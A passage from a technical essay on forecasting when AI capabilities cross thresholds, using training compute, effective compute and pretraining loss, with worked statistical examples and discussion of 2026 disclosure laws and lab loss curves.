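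California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. Developers have to publish safety frameworks and a report on each new model that qualifies, but they don't have to include the compute figure in either. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar on both points.

A forecaster can therefore learn at most which side of a threshold a model is on. If most of the 2026 Claude models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53's threshold doesn't cover them. McCandlish warned of such gaps, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the law, but unless developers had to publish their compute figures, forecasters would gain only another lower bound on a model's training compute.

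### Why the gaps aren't random

The companies with the most capable models disclose the least about training compute, so a forecaster who drops the undisclosed models biases the trend as well as losing precision. Both models that beat AISI's cyber trend, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, come from developers that publish no figure.

Open-weight models are much easier to document because anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded file, but the number of training tokens still has to come from the developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta release open weights, yet all three scored in the bottom half of the transparency index. Epoch also has high-precision figures for some closed models, such as Grok-3 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro. The gap in documentation is mainly between three leading American companies and other developers.

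Developers that don't publish compute figures may also get more capability out of each FLOP. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but admits that Anthropic can't see their data. If so, a line fitted only to models with published figures would describe developers with less efficient methods, and could put the threshold at far more compute than a leading company would need.

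### Four ways to handle the missing figures

Dropping models with undisclosed training compute is reasonable if the question is about open-weight models, but it removes most of the recent points from a frontier trend. A forecaster who drops these models anyway should list them and their scores, so that readers can see what kind of model is missing.

The alternative is to keep every model and give the uncertain ones a range. An upper limit like Anthropic's helps, but the forecaster has to supply the lower one. If a 2026 Claude model used 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 0.68 OOMs above GPT-4, which is at 2.1 × 10²⁵. If it used 3 × 10²⁵, the gap is only 0.15 OOMs, and the same improvement in score implies a slope more than four times as steep. Showing both extremes is honest, but the range of slopes may be too wide to act on.

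Multiple imputation gives the values inside a range some weight. The forecaster draws a plausible compute figure for each undisclosed model, fits the trend, and repeats this with fresh draws. The final slope is the average over the fits. Its uncertainty has to include the disagreement between them, and the standard rule is

total variance = average variance within each fit + (1 + 1/m) × variance between fits

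where m is the number of fits. Suppose five fits give slopes of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 percentage points per OOM, each with a standard error of 1. The average is 10. The variance between the fits is 2.5, so the total variance is 1 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4, and the standard error is 2. A single imputation would have made the slope look twice as certain as it is.

Drawing each missing compute figure at random from a range of plausible values is probably the best available method for a frontier series, but it depends on where the draws come from. If the forecaster bases them on a growth trend over time, the compute axis becomes a copy of the date axis. Basing them on scores is circular, because the scores are then plotted against compute values they helped to set. Statisticians often let the outcome inform an imputed value, with random scatter added, but that assumes scores and compute are related in the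 same way for disclosed and undisclosed models, which is in doubt here. Information about cost, chips and model size is safer. Draws for models from the same developer should also be correlated, since an outsider who overestimated one Claude model has probably overestimated the others.

The last option is to fit the trend to a single well-documented model family. The Llama 3 models range from 7.2 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.7 OOMs, and Meta built them with similar methods and data. The slope across them is therefore close to the effect of compute alone, which a fit across several developers can't isolate. But Epoch's table has only three of them, all far behind the current frontier. A threshold at 10²⁸ FLOP would be 2.4 OOMs beyond the largest, so the forecaster would have to extrapolate over a wider range than the data cover and assume that Meta's 2024 methods represent those of whichever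 developer crosses the threshold first.

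## Fitting the trend against training compute

Once every model in the series has a compute figure, or a range for one, the forecaster can fit a line much like the one against release date:

log₁₀(h) = a + s × log₁₀(C)

Here h is the time horizon, C is the training compute in FLOP, and s is the slope. The fitted horizon grows by a factor of 10^s for each extra order of magnitude (OOM) of compute, or about 3.2 when s is 0.5. If the scores are percentages, the forecaster fits their log-odds instead, as with the biology tests.

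A straight line on these scales is a power law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple reason to expect one. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, and the model fails each step with a small probability ε. Its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the 50% horizon. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, so the horizon should rise as a power of compute too.

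This argument explains the shape of the trend better than its slope. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. That would make s only 0.15, but the slopes researchers have measured are three to five times steeper. One possible reason is that models can notice and correct their mistakes, which the argument doesn't account for.

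### From a compute level to a date

A compute fit reaches the threshold at an amount of compute, the crossing level. Starting from a model whose horizon and compute are known, the distance to it is

OOMs to crossing = log₁₀(threshold / current horizon) / s

Dividing that distance by the forecast growth in compute gives the time until the crossing:

years to crossing = OOMs to crossing / OOMs of compute growth per year

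The slope per year equals the slope per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute times the number of OOMs compute grows per year. If either number is 20% too high, the forecast slope per year will be 20% too high as well.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year (0.7 OOMs) since 2020. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, and it may end soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth would then slow to about 3.6-fold a year (0.55 OOMs), unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

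The growth rate also has to describe the same kind of model as the fitted line. Epoch's figure is for the largest training runs, but the most capable models may not need runs that large, so combining the figure with a line fitted to record-setting scores may give too early a date.

### METR's time horizons on a compute axis

The 2025 LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combined METR's 50% time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. The log-log slope was 0.694, so ten times the compute was associated with about 5 times the horizon. The fit had an R² of 0.73, and horizons correlated better with release date than with compute, which surprised the author. Using only four GPT models gave a slope of 0.509, or 3.2 times the horizon for ten times the compute. Those points were closer to their line, though a close fit is easy to get with only four points.

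Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and the threshold is 160 hours. To reach the threshold, the horizon must double 7.3 times, which is an increase of 2.2 OOMs. The table compares the two compute slopes with a date trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate.

| Trend | Extra compute needed | Years, if compute grows fourfold a year | Years, if fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
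| Release date, 7-month doubling | not needed | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compute, all models (0.694) | 3.2 OOMs | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Compute, four GPT models (0.509) | 4.3 OOMs | 7.2 | 6.2 |

If the one-hour model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the crossing level is about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the steeper slope and 2 × 10²⁹ on the shallower one. The steeper compute line nearly agrees with the date trend if compute grows fivefold, but with fourfold growth the compute slope would have to be 0.86 to match it.

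A commenter who appears to be the author later wrote that the data were no longer relevant, because Epoch lacked accurate compute figures for the closed reasoning models that had sped up the trend. The analysis is still useful for working out why the two axes give different results.

### Why the axes disagree

Better methods arrived along with more compute. The LessWrong post gives the example of Qwen2 72B, which took roughly the same compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. A trend against release date includes that improvement, but on a compute axis the two models are one above the other, and the improvement becomes scatter. When better methods coincide with a larger run, the slope includes the gains from both, which makes it steeper. A slope of 0.694 therefore reflects the effect of ten times the compute plus whatever improvement in methods usually came with it. That is fine for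 a forecast in which both continue together, but it overstates the gain from a larger run alone.

The effects of training compute and algorithmic progress may not be fully separable, even in principle. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. If that is right, developers would have gained much less from them without larger training runs, and a fit that attributes the gains to compute is partly correct.

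Another commenter on the post pointed out that selecting frontier models also weakens a compute fit. A small model enters METR's series only if it does unusually well for its size. Leaving out ordinary small models, which would score lower, narrows the range of compute and flattens the slope.

Backtests by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fit this explanation. They used earlier models' scores on six benchmarks to predict those of later models, with 38 models in total. Across all models, the typical error was about 10 percentage points when they predicted from compute and 15 when they predicted from date. For frontier models alone, both errors were about 12 points. Date gave better predictions than compute when they first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it to a benchmark score. However, there were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months.

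For a compute axis, Pimpale and colleagues also change how they choose frontier models, keeping a model if no model trained with less compute scored higher, whatever the release dates. A forecaster fitting on compute should do the same, because this rule keeps models that are the best for their compute even if a model trained with more had already beaten them.

The last cause is error in the compute figures. Random errors spread the points out horizontally, which flattens the fitted line:

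fitted slope = true slope × variance of true compute / (variance of true compute + variance of errors)

Errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted slope. Suppose the true compute values have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude (OOM), and the estimates are of Epoch's "Likely" grade (within a factor of ten). The errors then have a standard deviation of about 0.6 OOMs, and the fitted slope is 73% of the true one, so a true slope of 0.86 would appear as 0.63. In a frontier series where the standard deviation of compute is half as large, it would appear as 0.35. Release dates have almost no such error.

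Dividing the fitted slope by that fraction corrects it on average if the errors are unrelated to the true values. But this requires knowing how large the errors are, which we can only guess for closed models.

### Comparing models within one family

Fitting the trend within one model family largely separates the effects of compute and methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, that slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906).

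The estimated slope is about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the horizon. The slope is well below the LessWrong estimate of 0.694, as one would expect if that estimate includes the effect of better methods. But the data are weak, because the horizons for Llama came from a less careful version of METR's usual test and those for Qwen were inferred from ordinary benchmark scores.

A rough cross-check gives a wider range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and measured how it rose with compute within three generations of Llama. They also fitted a formula that converts the score into a time horizon. Multiplying the two slopes gives 0.66 for the first Llama models, 0.74 for Llama 2 and 0.44 for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 slope is close to Whitfill's, but the other two are about as steep as the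 LessWrong slope. Ho and colleagues trust their Llama 3.1 result less than the others, and each generation has only four models, so it is still unclear how much of the LessWrong slope comes from better methods.

Multiplying a within-family slope by compute growth alone gives a misleading date. In the 160-hour example, a slope of 0.454 and fourfold growth put the crossing 8.1 years away. This forecast applies if developers keep scaling up but their methods stop improving.

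With more data, the forecaster can keep every model and control for methods statistically. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression has separate terms for release period and developer, so the compute slope comes from comparing models that are similar in both. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of success, enough to raise a score of 40% to about 59%.

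Among major developers, the same increase would raise a 40% score to 67% for the smaller half of models, but only to about 52% for the larger half. A forecaster who measures the slope on smaller models may therefore overestimate the gain from the next frontier run. Some of the difference could be an artifact, because the compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, and errors in them would flatten the slope.

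Neither approach fully controls for post-training, which can differ greatly between models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by doing the post-training themselves. In their experiments, nearly 77,000 UK adults talked to models instructed to change their minds on political issues. Open-weight models with identical post-training shifted opinions by 1.83 percentage points more for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase, too small to distinguish from zero.

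Two versions of GPT-4o, which presumably had the same pretraining, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the study's overall trend predicts from a 100-fold increase in compute. Differences in post-training hid the effect of compute, so a forecaster with only commercial models to test could have wrongly concluded that persuasion doesn't depend on it.

### Adjusting for compute-optimal training

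The line from Whitfill and colleagues leveled off for the largest models. A likely reason is that Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on about the same 15.6 trillion tokens. That is 1,950 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and only 39 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Raw compute therefore overstates the capability of small models trained this way.

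The remedy is to replace each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same pretraining loss. David Owen used this adjustment in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), an early study of how benchmark scores vary with compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. That is a reason for caution with dangerous capability tests, which often consist of a few narrow tasks.

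The adjustment starts from a formula for pretraining loss that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are fitted constants. Let l = L − E, the part of the loss that training can still reduce. The cheapest model with the same loss would have

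N* = [A(α + β) / (lβ)]^(1/α) parameters and

D* = [B(α + β) / (lα)]^(1/β) tokens,

and the adjusted compute is 6 × N* × D*. With the constants from 2022 (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the Llama 3.1 models come out as follows.

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
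| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The smallest model could have reached its loss with half the compute. Moving it left widens the gap between the 8B and 70B models from 0.94 to 1.23 OOMs, while the gap between the 70B and 405B models shrinks slightly. The lower part of the curve becomes less steep and the upper part slightly steeper, which makes the curve straighter.

In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the adjustment raised the shared-slope R² from 0.906 to 0.949. Some leveling off remained, and a curve whose slope declines with compute fitted better, with an R² of 0.972. If the slope does decline, a straight line underestimates the compute level at which the trend crosses a threshold. The adjustment also requires parameter and token counts, so it is hard to apply to closed models.

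### When compute is the better axis

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger training run needs a compute axis, because it already knows its methods and wants to know what more compute would add. A within-family slope measures this. The slopes above range from 0.44 to 0.74, which means that doubling the horizon takes between 2.6 and 4.8 times the compute, so the compute needed is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

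Such estimates go out of date faster on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only about 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next few months. It held up well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics later models kept exceeding it. Cyber skills probably resemble mathematics, because in both fields developers can check answers automatically and train on them.

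Legislators who define a threshold in FLOP also need a compute axis, because they have to find the compute at which models reach a dangerous score. An ordinary fitted line describes the average model, and efficient developers will reach that score with less compute. An upper boundary on scores, like the one from Zhang and colleagues, is therefore safer.

The boundary also needs regular refitting. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over about two years. A legal compute threshold based on the first model to reach that score would have missed the later models that reached it with the least compute.

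Compute is also the better axis for comparing models of the same period. Release date can't explain why two models from the same month have different scores, but compute often can. A model far above the line for its period got more out of its compute than its peers did. One such result is weak evidence about its developer, though. Even after allowing for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile.

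## Adjusting compute for better algorithms

A fit against training compute treats a FLOP spent in 2023 and a FLOP spent in 2026 as equal, although developers now get more capability out of each one. Effective compute corrects for that:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the multiplier after t years is g^t. Suppose a developer trained one model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and its successor with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, while methods improved threefold a year. The successor's multiplier is 3² = 9, so its effective compute is 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2023 efficiency. The two models are 0.4 OOMs apart on a training compute axis and 1.35 OOMs apart on an effective compute axis.

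The forecaster fits the line as before, with effective compute on the horizontal axis. The time to the crossing becomes

years to crossing = OOMs to crossing / (OOMs of compute growth per year + OOMs of efficiency gain per year)

Adjusting compute for better algorithms requires a slope that describes the effect of compute alone, such as one fitted within a single model family. A slope fitted across developers already includes some of the gain from better methods, so adding a multiplier would count that gain twice.

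In the earlier 160-hour example, the within-family slope of 0.454 put the threshold 4.9 OOMs away, or 8.1 years at fourfold annual compute growth with no improvement in methods. If methods also improve threefold a year, the crossing is 4.5 years away, and if they improve sixfold, it is 3.5 years away. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which nobody can observe directly.

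### Estimating the multiplier

The older approach starts from pretraining loss. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. The formula is like the one for compute-optimal training, with extra terms that let each parameter and token count for more in later years. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), which is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

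The same formula turns a drop in loss into a multiplier. The part of the loss that training can still reduce falls as a power of compute, and with the 2022 constants the exponent is about 0.154:

multiplier = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)^(1/0.154)

A new method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% at the same compute is therefore worth about as much as doubling the compute.

Ho and colleagues (2025) used their combined benchmark score instead. They assumed that

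score = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from the three generations of Llama, for an average of 0.168, and then calculated b for each frontier model. It rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same increase in score from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply the compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

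A third approach is to pick a fixed score and track the least compute with which any model reaches it. Mertens and colleagues found that this compute fell 50-fold over two years on MMLU-Pro, or about sevenfold a year. This approach needs no assumption about how scores rise with compute. But a later, smaller model may have learned from the output of a larger one (distillation), and its training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. The approach also measures how fast others can catch up to an old level of capability, and the newest frontier runs may gain more or less from better algorithms than this rate suggests.

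*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and historical prices for running benchmarks. The rate at which these prices fall doesn't belong in a training multiplier, because they are prices for using a finished model.

Experiments can avoid comparing very different commercial models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models with combinations of public training recipes and public data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

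| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores of the most capable models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores of the most efficient models | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute for a modest MMLU-Pro score | 7 times |
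| Patel and Han | Small new training runs | 1.9 times |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Capability scores reflect gains from post-training, which pretraining loss leaves out. Patel and Han tested only public methods, on easy benchmarks, with runs more than a million times smaller than a frontier run. Their low figure is good evidence about small models, but only weak evidence about what a leading company achieves.

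The wide range from Ho and colleagues comes instead mainly from uncertainty about k. If compute does less to raise scores, better methods must account for more of the progress. The Llama 3.1 models give a low k of 0.12 and an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year, while Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain. With the slope of 0.454, the full range of 1- to 50-fold a year would put the 160-hour crossing 8.1 years away at the low end and 2.1 years away at the high end.

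### An axis that contains the answer

All the estimates based on released models infer the multiplier from performance, so using it to explain performance can be circular.

The circle is complete if each model gets its own multiplier. With the formula from Ho and colleagues, and b₀ for the quality of methods in the reference year, effective compute is

ln(effective compute) = ln(training compute) + (b − b₀)/k = (score − b₀)/k

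Effective compute no longer depends on training compute. It is now just the capability score in other units, so plotting the score against it gives a perfect straight line whatever the data. Plotting scores from a test of cyber skills instead would help only a little, as is also the case when compute figures are inferred from benchmark scores.

Using one average rate of improvement for all models is better. The axis then combines training compute and release date, and a model can lie above or below the line. But the rate still comes from past scores, so the forecast reproduces the past trend as long as compute keeps growing at its past pace. The table illustrates this with the values of k and b estimated from the three Llama generations, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

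| Family used for k | Efficiency gain per year | Yearly rise in score | Yearly rise if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 times | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The efficiency gains differ by a factor of five, yet the forecasts in the third column are almost the same. They are also close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured directly against release date. The forecasts agree because Ho and colleagues calculated the gain from methods by subtracting the effect of compute from the total, so any progress that k does not explain is attributed to methods.

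The cancellation works only if the slope and the multiplier come from the same fit. A forecaster who takes a low slope from one study and a high multiplier from another may get a crossing date that is much too early or much too late. In the 160-hour example, a multiplier of 3.4 a year would match the seven-month date trend exactly, but that match would not be evidence that 3.4 is right.

Effective compute is worth the trouble mainly when the forecaster expects compute growth to change. If compute growth stopped, the score would keep rising at 46% to 69% of its current pace, depending on the family. A date trend can't provide this kind of estimate. But effective compute is also most uncertain in this case, because the choice of k no longer cancels out.

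The forecaster can reduce the circularity by estimating the rate on models released before some date and testing it on later ones. Controlled experiments like Patel and Han's avoid it because the researchers choose the compute, but only the companies can afford such experiments at frontier scale.

### Gains that grow with scale

Using a single multiplier also means assuming that a better method helps small and large runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In the example, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

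If that gain kept growing at the same rate per OOM, it would be 8.7-fold at 10²⁸ FLOP. A forecaster who measured the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP and applied it to the larger run would understate effective compute by 0.34 OOMs. Applying a multiplier measured at the frontier to a small developer would overstate effective compute, because the method would help much less at that developer's scale.

There is evidence that the benefit of an algorithmic improvement can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of its estimated gains to two changes that help more at larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that their own small experiments miss a similar effect. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP don't measure this benefit. Careful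 data selection, by contrast, may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

Ho and colleagues recognize that the yearly gain could be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this and assumed the two rates are equal. This makes the last column of the table above less reliable. If some of the gain from methods depends on runs getting larger, those figures would understate the slowdown in progress once runs stopped growing.

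Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. The scale of their runs changes little in that time, so this distortion would be small in their internal figures. An outsider comparing 2019 with 2025 can't assume the same. It would help to state the compute level at which a multiplier applies and to avoid using it more than an OOM or two from that level.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

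Effective compute has also been used to decide when to run safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Under an October 2024 revision, a fourfold rise still triggered a full assessment, as did six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

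How often the fourfold rule requires a test depends on the multiplier. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute quadruples in about six months. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, quadrupling would take three months. A company can estimate the multiplier from its own experiments, but outsiders cannot check when a test is due.

By 2026 Anthropic had turned to a capability index, introducing its own version of Epoch AI's index in the policy evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index is based on test results, so it needs neither a compute figure nor a multiplier. But the company has to test a model first, so the index can't give advance warning the way planned compute can.

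### Pretraining loss as a measured axis

Developers can avoid estimating the multiplier by using pretraining loss as the x-axis. More compute and better pretraining methods both lower the loss, and developers can measure it directly.

Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model reads a text and, at each step, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because real text is partly unpredictable.

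On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same text, which came from its own codebase and was kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, plotted the losses against release date and fitted two connected straight lines, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

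Steady growth in compute would not produce that shape. If compute grows fivefold a year, the 2022 formula implies that the reducible loss shrinks by about 22% a year, so each year's drop should be smaller than the one before. Something else must have changed, either in the models or in the measurement.

Pretraining methods may really be improving faster. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December that many recent capability gains came from better algorithms and not just more compute, and that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. If pretraining methods are improving faster, any multiplier estimated on data up to 2025 is already too low.

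The improvements may instead have built up over several years and reached the released models all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI concentrated on post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which had a similar loss to GPT-5.5, released over a year later. Part of the drop in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI's main series to a level the company had already reached.

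If this explanation is right, the recent pace won't last. Since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by an average of just under 0.05 a year, which is twice the earlier rate but about a third of the rate since February.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is also an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have adjusted for the change. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 22.5. Its average loss per token is 0.90 if it is split into 25 tokens and 1.13 if it is split into 20 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat, but they can't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

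The text used to measure this loss is all code, so a developer who puts more code in the training data will lower it by more than the loss on ordinary prose. That would exaggerate progress for a forecaster interested in biology, but perhaps less so for one interested in hacking.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. If the 2026 models lay on the old curve of loss against compute, larger runs would explain the acceleration. If they lay well below it, the cause would have to be better methods or the measurement. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures needed for the plot.

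### Equal loss, different scores

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with the loss curve for Claude. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the last points on Anthropic's curve are three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Forecasters should keep these three models separate from the released ones, for the same reason as on a release-date axis.

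Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's scores without a better base model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and oaoage give the same figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Index score |
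|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. For comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores about 12 points higher than GPT-5 (August 2025) on Epoch AI's own version of the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller gain at nearly equal loss, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140.

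GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. Loss correctly ranks it against GPT-4o, which is also not a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, matching o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o through pretraining alone would require a drop in loss of about 0.06, which would take nearly three years at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Two models are far too few for a reliable slope, but they give an idea of how much a loss axis can miss.

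The same gap affects effective compute. GPT-4o and o3 would have nearly equal effective compute under a multiplier based on loss, but o3 would have many times more under one based on the index. Both multipliers are valid, but a forecaster who wants to predict success at cyberattacks needs the gain on tasks. The threefold and sixfold estimates above also shouldn't be averaged, because they measure different quantities.

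Faisal reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A date forecast from loss for crossing a capability threshold is therefore closer to a latest date than a best guess. Developers may reach the threshold sooner by improving post-training, with little change in loss.

### Fitting a trend on loss

A forecaster who still wants to use loss, perhaps because a developer publishes it but not compute, should fit each developer separately and compare only models with similar post-training. It also helps to plot the logarithm of the reducible loss, which falls steadily as compute grows. This requires estimating the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the problems with the measure. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 removed 7% of the reducible loss if the floor for OpenAI's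 text is 0.5, but 14% if the floor is 0.7, which would make the step about twice as long on the axis.

No particular loss corresponds to the ability to break into a hardened network, so the threshold has to come from another source. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The forecaster first has to fit task scores against loss to find the loss at which they cross the threshold, then forecast when loss will fall that far. The date depends heavily on the rate of decline. A further drop of 0.05 would take 2.3 years at the old pace of 0.022 a year and about four months at the new pace of 0.156.

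Pachocki published the losses partly to propose shared limits, which developers would agree not to pass until they could monitor their models better. Such limits would make the measure less reliable as an axis. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but point out that a company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. A developer could also switch to predicting several tokens at once without meaning to evade the limit, and it would be unclear how to compare the new model's loss with the old series.

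## Counting post-training and inference compute

OpenAI's o3 scores far above GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss, and pretraining FLOP can't explain the gap either. A pretraining FLOP figure leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, for generating training data, for training any larger model that the model learned from, and for running the model during the test. Developers have sharply increased reinforcement learning and inference compute since late 2024, so these omissions affect new models more than old ones.

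### How large the omitted parts can be

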